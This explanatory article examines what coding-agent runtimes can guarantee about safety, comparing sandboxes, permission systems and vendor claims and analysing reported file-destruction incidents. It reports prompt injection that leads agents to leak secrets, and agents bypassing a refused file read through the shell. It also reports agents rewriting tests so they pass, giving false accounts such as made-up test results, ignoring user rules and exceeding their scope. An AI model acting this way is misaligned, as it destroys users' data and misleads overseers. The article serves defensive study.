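# What a coding agent's runtime can and cannot guarantee about safety

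## How a coding agent runs commands and what a guarantee would be

A coding agent is a large language model joined to a program that carries out the model's requests on a computer, such as reading a file, changing a line, running tests or installing a package. The model only produces text, so the program carries out any action the agent takes on a disk or network. That program is the runtime, which many papers call the harness. Well-known coding agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Cursor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using such products in the millions.

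Many of these agents run on the developer's own machine, which also holds other projects and saved passwords. Vendors therefore make promises about what an agent cannot do there, but these promises are hard to compare. A promise that the agent cannot write outside the project might rely on an operating system limit, a pattern the runtime checks against the text of a command, or a sentence in the prompt. These give very different amounts of protection, depending on which program does what when the agent acts.

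### One request, from prompt to result

When a developer types "fix the failing test", the runtime wraps those words in a much longer prompt before sending them to the model. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex's prompt includes general instructions, a description of the limits on commands and of when to ask permission, the current folder, the user's shell, and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description, and parameters. The shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a folder to run it in, and a time limit.

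The model then replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. In Bolin's example, the model calls the shell tool with a command that prints the project's README file. The runtime runs the command, adds the output to the conversation under the same identifier as the call, and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies again. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when a reply contains no tool call.

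Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows almost the same request through Claude Code. The model first uses the shell tool to run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project, and three tests fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs `npm test` again. The tests pass, and the model ends with a sentence of plain text. This is a small job, but a session can run to hundreds of rounds.

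When a model makes a tool call, the runtime controls whether it runs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". The runtime can carry out the request, refuse it, or ask a person to decide. According to Anthropic's documentation, `npm test` triggers an approval request in Claude Code's Manual mode. The request shows the command, the description "Run the test suite" and a choice of answers, one of which is to stop asking about commands of that form. If a rule refuses the call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result. The loop normally continues, and the model typically tries to finish the task another way.

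### Where the runtime hands over control

Different programs carry out the edit and the test run, though the two look much alike in a transcript. Editing is a built-in tool, so the runtime's own code opens the file, makes the replacement and saves the result. The runtime has the file's path before it touches the disk, so it can check that the path is inside the workspace, the folder the user gave the agent to work in, and reject the edit if it isn't.

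To run `npm test`, the runtime passes the command to a shell as a string of text. The shell starts npm, which looks up the project's test script, and the script starts a test runner that loads the project's code and any third-party packages it uses. Any of these programs can open files, start other programs or contact the network. The runtime has access to the string before the command runs and the printed output afterwards, but to very little of what happens in between. Rules on built-in tools do not apply to what these programs do. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 77 of them a shell command did something that a policy on the built-in tools would have blocked, such as reading a file that the runtime had just refused to open.

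The software consultancy Scott Logic points out that a check before execution can only block a program or allow it, and does not constrain what the program does once it is running. This limit matters more for coding agents because they write the code they run. An agent with permission to edit test files and run the tests effectively has permission to run any code. Removing the shell would limit the agent to built-in tools, which cover a fixed list of operations, and an agent that cannot run a project's tests or build is of limited use to a programmer.

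A tool server is an outside program that offers tools to the agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol. The runtime only forwards the arguments and waits for an answer, while the server does the work, possibly on another machine. Codex limits its own shell commands with a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a process, but Bolin notes that the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tool servers have to supply their own protections.

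A coding agent's commands run with the developer's own privileges. Operating systems grant access mainly by user account, so a program normally gets the same access as the user who starts it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes other projects, login keys and any cloud accounts the developer is signed in to. The workspace indicates where the user wants the work to happen, but it doesn't restrict an unconfined shell command.

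The alternative is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. Coding agents understandably don't follow it by default, because package managers write to shared folders, programs read configuration from the home directory, and hardly anyone can list in advance what a given build will need.

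### Three sources of harm

The most obvious source of harm is the model's own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that the model took a wrong action in 130 of their 290 reports. In one case, the model tried to delete a file named `~`. A shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. Other mistakes don't damage the disk but defeat the purpose of the work. For example, a model asked to fix a failing test may rewrite the test so that it passes.

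Anthropic defines prompt injection as an attempt to override or manipulate an AI assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. A third party can put that text in a source file, a bug report, a web page or anything else the model reads while working. Tool results go into the same conversation as the developer's request, and nothing in the loop itself prevents the model from following an instruction that arrives in one. Zhong and colleagues count 21 reports of prompt injection, including cases in which the agent leaked secrets.

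A hostile tool or dependency can do harm even when the model behaves correctly. Zhong and colleagues consider an agent that builds a project containing a malicious third-party package. The package's build script reads the user's login key and changes the shell configuration. The model chose the right build command, and a developer asked to approve it would see nothing wrong with it. A tool server that does something other than what it advertises poses the same kind of threat.

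These sources of harm require different evidence. A better model makes fewer mistakes and may resist more injections, but it has no effect on a build script that has already started. Attackers also look for gaps in a protection, so one that works against accidents may fail against an attacker. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a 1972 report for the US Air Force, Anderson complained that the commercial systems of the day had controls only "to contain accidents or errors". Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that such controls can be good enough that any breach is probably deliberate, but still thought it wrong to claim that they provide security. Many protections in coding agents are of this type. They are worth having against a clumsy command, but someone who has studied them can get around them.

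### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee has the form *for every action in set A, under assumptions B, effect E cannot occur*. If a vendor doesn't specify A, B and E, nobody can check the claim.

In a modest guarantee, A is every call to the built-in edit tool, and E is a change to any file outside the workspace. B is that the runtime compares paths correctly, even when a link in one folder points into another, that no other process swaps a file between the comparison and the write, and that the operating system behaves as documented. A programmer can read the edit tool's code and argue that the claim holds. But most people would understand a promise that the agent cannot write outside the project to cover every tool call. If A is expanded to include them all, an unconfined shell tool makes the claim false, even though the edit tool is unchanged.

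E must also be defined carefully, as something that happens to files, processes or outside systems rather than as the text of a command. For example, a Claude Code user can add a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a remote server. Anthropic states that the runtime, not the model, enforces such rules. But the company also warns that a rule of this kind matches the text of the command and "isn't a security boundary around the program", so the same push written in a different form does not match. The runtime therefore blocks commands spelled a certain way, which does not guarantee that code stays on the machine.

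UT Austin teaches students to ask what a permission system lets an agent touch and when the agent must ask for approval. Only a limit on what the agent can touch can be a guarantee, meaning that it holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. An approval request guarantees at most a pause, and what happens next depends on the user.

Saltzer and Schroeder explained why claims of this form are so hard to prove. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving it means showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. Stating A and B makes that task finite. It also lets vendors make almost any guarantee true by shrinking A or adding to B until the guarantee protects very little.

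### Complete mediation and the trusted base

A check can make an effect impossible only if every route to that effect passes through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were concerned with shared computers, where one user might write a program to get at another user's data. Three years earlier, Anderson had described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, programs or devices against a list of what the user may do. He required that users be unable to tamper with the mechanism, that the system invoke it on every reference, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

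For a coding agent, the principle's application depends on what counts as an access. Every tool call passes through the runtime, so a runtime can achieve complete mediation of tool calls. But the things worth protecting are mostly files, and when a test runner opens a file, the request goes to the operating system without passing through the runtime again. A check on every file access therefore has to happen at the operating system level. This is the argument for sandboxes and for Zhong and colleagues' proposal to build the controls into the filesystem.

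Saltzer and Schroeder also advised suspicion of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The "don't ask again" option in an approval request is one such scheme. The user approves the text `npm test`, but what the command does depends on a script and on code that the agent may edit after the approval.

A guarantee's trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Calling these parts "trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on them. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. Joshi leaves the model and everything it reads outside a runtime's trusted base. Scott Logic gives a further reason to exclude the model. The company that hosts it could attach extra tool calls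 to its replies, and a runtime without protections would run them.

Anderson gave a test for finding easily overlooked members of the trusted base. If a system suspends its checks for some programs, those programs are part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements. His example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The hardware suspended most of that checking while the operating system ran on the user's behalf, so the operating system became part of the security apparatus. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too big for anyone to analyse completely. An unsandboxed shell tool has the same defect on a larger scale. Anyone who claims that `npm test` will leave files outside the workspace alone is trusting the shell, npm, the test runner and every package the project loads.

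### Rates and instructions

A guarantee differs from a measured success rate, and Zhong and colleagues provide both for their filesystem, YoloFS. It keeps an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. This guarantee comes from the design and holds whatever the model does, provided that the filesystem's code is correct and the changes go through it. Zhong and colleagues also gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and in 8 of them the agent detected the damage and undid it. That rate depends on the models and the tasks, so it doesn't guarantee the result on another task. In the other 3 tasks, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them because they were in the staging area.

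Even a test record with no failures gives only a rate. A safeguard that fails 3 percent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting through a hundred independent trials without a failure. Anderson wrote that when the "tiger teams" of his day, specialists who tested computers by trying to break into them, failed to get in, the only conclusion was that the security of the system remained unknown. Joshi divides the intended behaviour of one runtime into 83 clauses and marks 56 of them "Tested", which for a clause about every case means that no counterexample appeared in the cases tried. Rates are still useful, and for a question such as whether the model will choose a sensible command, a rate is probably the best that anyone can offer.

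Instructions to the model are weaker still, because they usually come with no figure for how often the model follows them. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic describes the contents as context, not enforced configuration, with "no guarantee of strict compliance". Joshi thinks a sentence in the prompt can change how likely a habit is but can't ensure or prevent it. In one case, asking the model not to repeat its closing message left duplicates as frequent as before. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model failed to follow explicit user instructions. Sometimes it ignored an instruction that was still in the conversation. In 28 reports the instruction had dropped out of the conversation, which can happen when the runtime condenses a long session to make room. Improving the model would not fix this, because the model no longer has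 the instruction.

A developer who writes "never touch the production database" in such a file makes the agent less likely to touch it. To guarantee that the agent can't, the developer has to make sure that no process the agent can start, and no tool server it can call, has a way to log in to the database.

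## Reading what products promise and what they exclude

Vendors seldom state a guarantee as a set of actions, a list of assumptions and an effect. A coding agent's documentation usually spreads these over a permissions page, a sandboxing page and a list of limitations, and a promise on one page often depends on a setting that appears only on another. Zhong and colleagues compared Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor, Microsoft's VS Code Copilot and OpenCode. All six have a policy for what built-in tools may do to files, five come with rules for shell commands, and five offer a sandbox. The products differ in which protections are on at first launch, and the vendors differ in how much they claim for those protections.

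### Promises to ask first

Anthropic now describes Claude Code's approval requests more exactly than it used to. In an earlier version of its security page, Anthropic stated that write operations were "strictly confined to the project scope" and presented this as a clear security boundary. It now writes that, in Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it, but that a shell command the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can". The earlier statement could only have been true of the built-in tools, because the sandbox was optional then too.

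Manual mode is also no longer the usual starting point. In August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It has since extended this default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, so many were probably no longer reading them. The company states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Scripted runs start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to grant it. So "Claude Code asks before it edits a file" describes Manual mode, but a new user in a terminal will probably be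 in auto mode.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in its default preset edits files and runs commands inside the workspace without asking, but requests approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retired a stricter policy, `untrusted`, which asked before any command outside a known-safe set. A team that wants a person to see every commit or push now has to write a rule for those commands.

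Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that even Copilot's manual setting does not prompt for every action, because rules and saved approvals can let calls through. Copilot can ask before it edits sensitive files, but this does not stop it from reading them or stop a shell command from changing them.

OpenCode's *Security*, which a fork of the project reproduces, claims the least. It describes the permission system as a "UX feature" that helps users stay aware of what the agent is doing, and says the system is not designed to provide security isolation. It lists sandbox escapes as out of scope because OpenCode has no sandbox.

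### Promises about the sandbox

Codex turns its sandbox on by default, with no network access and with writes limited to the workspace. The workspace includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`, but a few folders inside it are read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's version history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. For folders not under version control, Codex recommends read-only access instead.

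Claude Code's and Copilot's sandboxes are both off until the user turns them on. Microsoft notes that Copilot's sandbox, once on, allows outbound network access by default, so a sandboxed command can send data out unless someone has restricted that access. A sandboxed command in Codex has no network connection unless someone grants one.

Readers should compare the benefits a vendor claims with the limitations it lists, even when both are on the same page. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* promised that if an attacker took control of Claude Code through prompt injection, the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure". It also said that a sandboxed command could not contact any domain the user had not allowed. Further down, under limitations, Anthropic explained that the proxy relaying the sandbox's network traffic relies on the hostname that the command supplies, so a command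 could disguise its destination and reach a host the user had not allowed. The earlier claims were therefore true only with qualification. The current page omits the promise, and Anthropic now writes that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

Read access is another common gap. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, and Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to block. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for the university's staff and students, says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

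### What each control covers

The table below compares three controls: path policies on built-in tools, filters on the text of shell commands, and sandboxes. It also includes hooks, commands that a user or project configures the runtime to run at fixed points, such as before each tool call. The first two columns apply generally because they follow from where the runtime performs the check. The sandbox column varies by product.

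| What acts | Path policy | Command filter | Sandbox, when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | Yes | No | Codex: yes. Claude Code: no |
| Shell commands | No, except through Claude Code's sandbox | Yes, by their text | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor: yes. Copilot: supported processes. OpenCode: no sandbox |
| Child processes | No, with the same exception | No | Same as the command that started them |
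| Tool servers | No, though the runtime can refuse the call | No | Claude Code, Codex: no. OpenCode: no sandbox, and outside its trust boundary |
| Hooks | No | No | Claude Code: no. OpenCode: no sandbox |

The exception for Claude Code works in one direction only. If a user writes a rule that stops the built-in Read tool from opening a file, Claude Code adds the file's path to the sandbox's restrictions, so a sandboxed shell command can't open it either. But if the user blocks the file only in the sandbox settings, the Read tool can still open it.

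OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes limits on both the commands Codex spawns and its built-in file operations, while Bolin's account mentioned only the shell tool. Neither account covers tool servers, one kind of which runs as a local process started by a command, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*. Codex always asks before calling a tool that the server has labelled destructive, but that protection depends on the labels being accurate.

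The next table gives the defaults. The defaults for Gemini CLI and Cursor, and all the counts of command rules, come from Zhong and colleagues.

| Product | Edits in the project | Built-in access outside it | Built-in command rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No routine prompt in auto mode; asks in Manual | No routine prompt in auto mode; asks in Manual | About 150 | Off |
| Codex | Allowed | Asks before edits | 120 | On, network off |
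| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refused | 75 | Off |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refused | 122 | Off; network open when on |
| OpenCode | Allowed | Asks | 10 | None |

"With fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the product offers to run it again outside it. Codex also does this, through its approval requests.

Parts of the comparison that Zhong and colleagues published in September 2026 are already out of date. It lists Claude Code as asking before it writes to the project, which is now true only outside auto mode. It lists Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts a process's file access, as the basis of Codex's sandbox, but OpenAI now names bubblewrap, which gives a command a restricted view of the filesystem, and seccomp, which filters the requests a program can make to the operating system. It also lists Codex as refusing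 to write outside the project, but according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex asks for permission. The main entries for the other products still match their documentation. Copilot's sandbox is optional, and OpenCode has none. Because the comparison gives only one sandbox mechanism per product, it omits a difference on native Windows, where Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed and Codex has a sandbox.

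Zhong and colleagues also list no custom path rules for Codex. OpenAI has since introduced permission profiles, still in beta, which can make chosen files unreadable. But according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, these profiles do not combine with older sandbox settings such as `sandbox_mode`. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally ignores the user's default profile. A developer who wrote a profile to hide a file of secrets could lose that protection because of a line in a different file.

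Configuration files can be a risk. OpenCode's policy excludes malicious ones because "Users control their own config". That is reasonable for files the user wrote, but a configuration file can also arrive in a cloned repository, and the other vendors plan for that. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that Codex ignores a project's own settings, hooks and rules until the user marks the project as trusted. VS Code has a similar trust step, but once the user trusts a project, the tool servers it lists can start without another prompt. Claude Code doesn't let a project's settings file select auto mode or turn off the sandbox's file restrictions.

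### Turning "the agent is sandboxed" into a claim

Anthropic documents Claude Code in enough detail that a company using it could replace "the agent is sandboxed", as a statement to its staff, with a claim that someone could check.

The sandbox applies to shell commands that the model requests and to the processes they start. It does not cover built-in tools, tool servers, hooks or, in most sessions, commands that the developer types. By design, users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox, and the model can ask to rerun a command outside it if the command fails inside. A rule that allows all `curl` commands also approves such a retry, so the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. Users can turn retries off, but before version 2.1.285 a project's settings file could turn them back on, so a claim about the sandbox's coverage has to name a version.

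By default, sandboxed commands can write to the working directory, any folders the user has added, and a temporary directory. The sandbox still blocks writes to some files in these locations, such as Claude Code's settings, because a command that could edit them could grant itself more access. If the working directory is a linked git worktree (a second working copy of a repository), commands can also write to most of the main repository's `.git` folder.

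The list of allowed network hosts starts empty. When a command tries to reach an unlisted host, Claude Code may, depending on the mode, ask the user, have the classifier review the host or, if permissions are bypassed, allow the connection. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes it refuse in every mode. Even this doesn't guarantee that commands never reach another host, because the proxy checks only the hostname it receives.

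The sandbox runs on macOS, Linux and WSL2, which is a Linux environment inside Windows. On Linux and WSL2, an optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without the filter, a command may be able to act through an unconfined local service. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the host. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit.

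A defensible version of the company's sentence would be:

> We run Claude Code 2.1.285 or later on macOS, Linux or WSL2, with the sandbox on and the seccomp filter installed where it applies. We have turned off unsandboxed retries, excluded no commands, set a strict list of allowed hosts, turned on `failIfUnavailable`, and left all other sandbox settings at their defaults. Shell commands that the model requests, and any processes they start, can write only inside the working directory, the folders we have added, a temporary directory and, for a linked worktree, the main repository's `.git` folder. They can read most files that the user can read. The proxy refuses hostnames not on our list. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code exits. This claim does not cover built-in tools, tool servers, hooks or commands that staff type.

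This still assumes that the operating system, the proxy and Anthropic's sandbox code work correctly, and that nobody changes the settings. If an administrator turns off retries through centrally managed settings, Claude Code also ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox, so those settings can't make the claim false without anyone noticing.

For Codex, the same four words would lead to a different claim. It would cover built-in file operations and native Windows, and by default it would rule out all network access for commands. Its entry for a missing sandbox would again depend on the version. OpenAI's documentation describes a bundled replacement when bubblewrap is absent, and a warning at startup. Vaughan reports that by the end of August 2026 OpenAI had made Codex's sandboxes fail closed, so Codex stops instead of continuing unprotected. For Copilot, the claim could not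 cover the network until someone had restricted network access.

### Enforce limits in the product, or leave them to the user

OpenAI argues for building the limits into the product. It writes in its documentation that users with a sandbox "aren't just trusting the agent's intentions", because the limits hold whatever the agent tries to do. Codex also needs fewer approvals, since routine work inside the sandbox can proceed without them. A built-in sandbox can be on by default, so it protects people who never read a security page. It can also use information from the runtime. For instance, Claude Code protects its own settings files, and when the sandbox blocks a connection, it gives the model the host's name so the model can tell what went wrong.

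Companies have another reason to prefer a built-in sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, it is the only form of isolation that Claude Code itself can enforce across an organisation. A team can put a container configuration in its repository, but Claude Code can still run outside the container, so the company needs other software to prevent that.

In an engineering article, Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from it. Developers can exclude such tools, but an excluded command runs with the developer's full access, so each exclusion slightly narrows the claim above.

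OpenCode, by contrast, promises no isolation and tells users who need it to run the whole program in a Docker container or a virtual machine. A container gives a group of processes their own view of files and the network, while a virtual machine also has its own operating system kernel. The boundary then surrounds the runtime and any tool servers and hooks that run inside, so a mistake in the runtime's permission code does not open it. This removes the runtime from the trusted base, which is an advantage because these programs change often.

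Anthropic gives much the same advice for riskier work. It tells users who skip permission prompts to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime, which can confine an entire program. It considers the ordinary sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs because it covers only shell commands. OpenAI tells users who rely on a container as their boundary to run Codex inside it with Codex's own sandbox turned off.

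But a container protects only what the user keeps out of it. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's login credentials. It recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories. Anthropic warns more generally that any agent with outgoing network access can leak whatever it can read, and any agent with a writable copy of the project can damage that code. Someone who installs OpenCode and starts work without setting up a container has only the permission prompts, which its maintainers say are not there for security.

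OpenCode's policy is easier to state truthfully, but it leaves an ordinary user with less protection. For a developer working on familiar code and watching the session, a sandbox that is already on is probably more useful than a stronger boundary they would have to build. For unattended work or an unfamiliar repository, a container or virtual machine is the better choice, if it holds few credentials and has a short list of permitted network hosts. A team that uses one has to write its guarantee about that environment, naming the folders it shares with the host machine, the credentials inside it and the addresses it can reach.

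## How agents destroy files: reported cases and their causes

Which of these limits matters most depends on how agents lose files in practice. The broadest evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue trackers, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 runtimes, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

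The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, in which someone confirmed harm. Another 49 are exploits, which demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 are weaknesses, flaws that nobody had shown to cause damage. The researchers first labelled the harms and causes in 100 reports by hand, and an AI agent then labelled all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest, and refined their definitions as they went.

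### The damage

Among the 207 incidents and exploits, the most common kind of damage was a bad write (44 percent), followed by deletion (39 percent) and leaked secrets (17 percent). Agents replaced working code with placeholder stubs, cut files to zero bytes, or swapped real content for invented data. One agent overwrote a credentials file while adding a single variable and lost the file's other contents.

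In 42 percent of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project to system files (15 percent), the user's other files (14 percent) or secrets (13 percent). A sandbox that blocks writes outside the workspace would have helped mainly with the first two groups, or about 29 percent of the reports. It wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting a source file inside the project or reading a key.

An agent's closing message is weak evidence that the files are intact. In cases where the report recorded the agent's reaction, 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21 percent recognised the harm and apologised, and 11 percent gave a false account, such as made-up test results. One agent deleted a user's uncommitted files, presented old versions as the recovered ones, and then deleted everything again.

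Users noticed the damage at once in 83 percent of the reports where this was known, later in 10 percent, and never in 8 percent. The reports in the last group come from security researchers and mostly involve credentials that an attacker could steal silently. These figures probably overstate how quickly people notice, because users who never discover a loss don't report it.

Among reports that gave the outcome, 40 percent describe losses that nobody could fully reverse (23 percent total and 17 percent partial). The damage was easy to repair in another 31 percent, often with git, and took substantial work, such as restoring a backup, in the remaining 29 percent. Making a copy first did not always help. In one case, an agent copied 110 legal documents before deleting the originals, but the files it copied were empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud.

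### Causes that overlap

Zhong and colleagues group causes under the model, the runtime and the user, and a report can count under more than one group. The three totals add up to 491, an average of between one and two groups per report.

| Where the fault lay | Cause | Reports | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | Wrong action | 130 | Told to delete only the files it had created, the agent deleted all the project's code |
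| | Instructions not followed | 56 | The agent discarded three days of set-aside work with a git command that the user's rules prohibited |
| | Prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led the agent to send out a project's secrets |
| Runtime (218) | Failed guardrail | 147 | The runtime refused to open a file, and the agent printed it from the shell |
| | Rigid policy | 130 | A user turned off delete protection to clear some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project |
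| User (105) | Automatic approval | 80 | The user had switched on a mode that allows every action |
| | Uninformative request | 31 | The user approved a routine-looking setup script that contained hidden code |

In 76 of the 130 wrong actions, the model pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files when the user asked for them to be archived. In 50 reports, it pursued the right goal but exceeded the scope of the request. Only 27 involve incorrect use of a tool, including misplaced quotation marks and unescaped tildes. These errors attract much of the attention because they can wipe a whole drive, but misunderstood requests are more common in the sample.

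The runtime has the highest total, but this does not mean that runtimes cause three quarters of losses. The causes cover all 290 reports, including the weaknesses, some of which describe no lost file. One is a complaint that Codex on Windows asked for approval of every shell command. The runtime's total also includes cases in which the model made the mistake and the runtime failed to stop it. How many of those count as runtime failures depends on what a runtime should be able to stop. Zhong and colleagues expect a fair amount from a runtime, since they designed YoloFS to catch many of these mistakes.

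In two cases the runtime itself destroyed files, and a better model would not have prevented either loss. Version 3.20.0 of Cline, another coding agent, deleted the last file it had edited when a task ended, because its code lacked a check. In Claude Code, an interruption left the shell in the wrong folder, so a command meant to empty a build folder ran at the top of the project and emptied that instead.

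Among user-side causes, automatic approval accounts for 80 of the 105 reports. Many of these users had switched off approval prompts because a session could produce hundreds of them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

### What public reports cannot show

Nobody knows how many sessions were run in total, so the 158 confirmed incidents in about two years could reflect a very small risk per session or a larger one that people seldom report. The counts also can't be used to rank the products by risk. Claude Code has more than three times as many reports as Copilot, but the products differ in how many people use them, how much freedom those people give them, and where users post complaints. The study drew 205 of its 290 reports from GitHub, so incidents are easier for it to find when a product's users report faults there.

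Dramatic losses are also more likely to become public. TechRadar published *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, but people rarely post about a configuration file with two wrong values. Quiet overwriting therefore probably accounts for more than 44 percent of actual cases, and wiped home directories for a smaller share than the reports suggest.

The study covers only files, so it leaves out most of what can go wrong in databases and cloud accounts. It also ends before several of the accidents that drew the most attention in 2026.

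A single well-documented report can still be enough to disprove a guarantee. If a vendor claims that an effect cannot occur, and it occurred under the vendor's stated conditions, the claim is false, however rare the case. Checking this requires knowing the exact sequence of events, including which protections were running. Three accidents are documented in enough detail to reconstruct much of what happened.

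### A tilde in a delete command

In December 2025 a Reddit user posted *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Claude later read the session's log and found that the agent had run one delete command with four targets: the folders `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`, and `~/`, the user's home directory. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, also quoted the passage identifying the cause.

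The shell replaced `~/` with the full path of the home directory before starting the delete program, so the program received four ordinary paths, and nothing marked the last one as a mistake. The command's options made the program delete folders and their contents without asking for confirmation. The user owned the files, so the operating system allowed the deletion.

The command removed the desktop, the keychain where macOS stores passwords, and Claude Code's login. The log ended with an error because the current working directory no longer existed, which suggests that the repository was inside the home directory.

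Nobody has established why the model added the fourth target. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* offers several guesses, including that the model took "clean up" to cover the home directory, but it has no evidence for any of them. Docker sells a sandbox for coding agents, so its claims about what would have prevented the accident deserve some caution.

The same expansion of `~` to the home directory has caused other losses. Docker describes a report from November 2025 in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder literally named `~` and later deleted the home directory while trying to remove that folder. *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session* (fegome90-cmd, 2025) reports a similar loss in Cursor in August 2025, with no backup. The vendor replied that it recommends running commands automatically only in an isolated environment, and that users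 can turn automatic running off or limit it to a list of allowed commands.

In a third case, Mike Wolak reported in October 2025 that Claude Code had deleted all his files on a Linux system running under Windows. gentic.news attributes this to tilde expansion, but Zhong and colleagues note in their summary that the logs did not capture the exact command, so the cause is uncertain. According to Docker, Wolak had not turned off permission prompts, so it would be wrong to assume that every victim of such a deletion had.

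Rules on Claude Code's built-in tools did not apply to the deletion in the December accident because it went through the shell. The Reddit post does not give the permission mode. If the user did see an approval request, the dangerous part was two characters at the end of a plausible line. Anthropic had released a sandbox for Claude Code on 20 October, but as gentic.news points out, users had to turn it on. A command confined to the repository could not have deleted the desktop or the keychain.

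The sandbox would have changed the outcome more than any other single control, but it would not have made the command harmless. The repository was apparently inside the home directory that the command was deleting, and the sandbox allows writes to the repository, so the user could still have lost its contents. Only a copy somewhere else, such as commits pushed to a remote server, would have protected them.

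### The `$HOME` deletions with GPT-5.6

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) records that he was using Ultra, a high-autonomy mode of Codex in which the main agent can hand parts of a job to sub-agents. During a cleanup, a sub-agent assigned to review work reportedly expanded `$HOME` to the wrong value and ran a recursive delete on his home directory. Shumer stopped the deletion before it finished.

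Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, explained the deletions in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" and found that, in the most common case, the user had enabled full access mode without the sandbox or auto review (where a second model checks risky actions). The model then tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, and deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake.

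`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. It normally holds the path of the user's home directory, and many programs use it to find their settings. It is reasonable to point `$HOME` at an empty temporary folder so that a test doesn't disturb the real settings, and to delete that folder when the test is over.

`$HOME` can now refer to either folder. A change to an environment variable applies only to the shell in which it is made and to programs started from that shell. If the agent sets `$HOME` in one shell and cleans up from a separate one, the second shell still has the original value, so the delete command looks correct but removes the user's real home directory. Sottiaux did not explain where the override failed, so this mechanism is likely but unconfirmed. In the December accident, `~/` was a mistake wherever the command ran, whereas deleting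 `$HOME` could be correct in one shell and disastrous in another.

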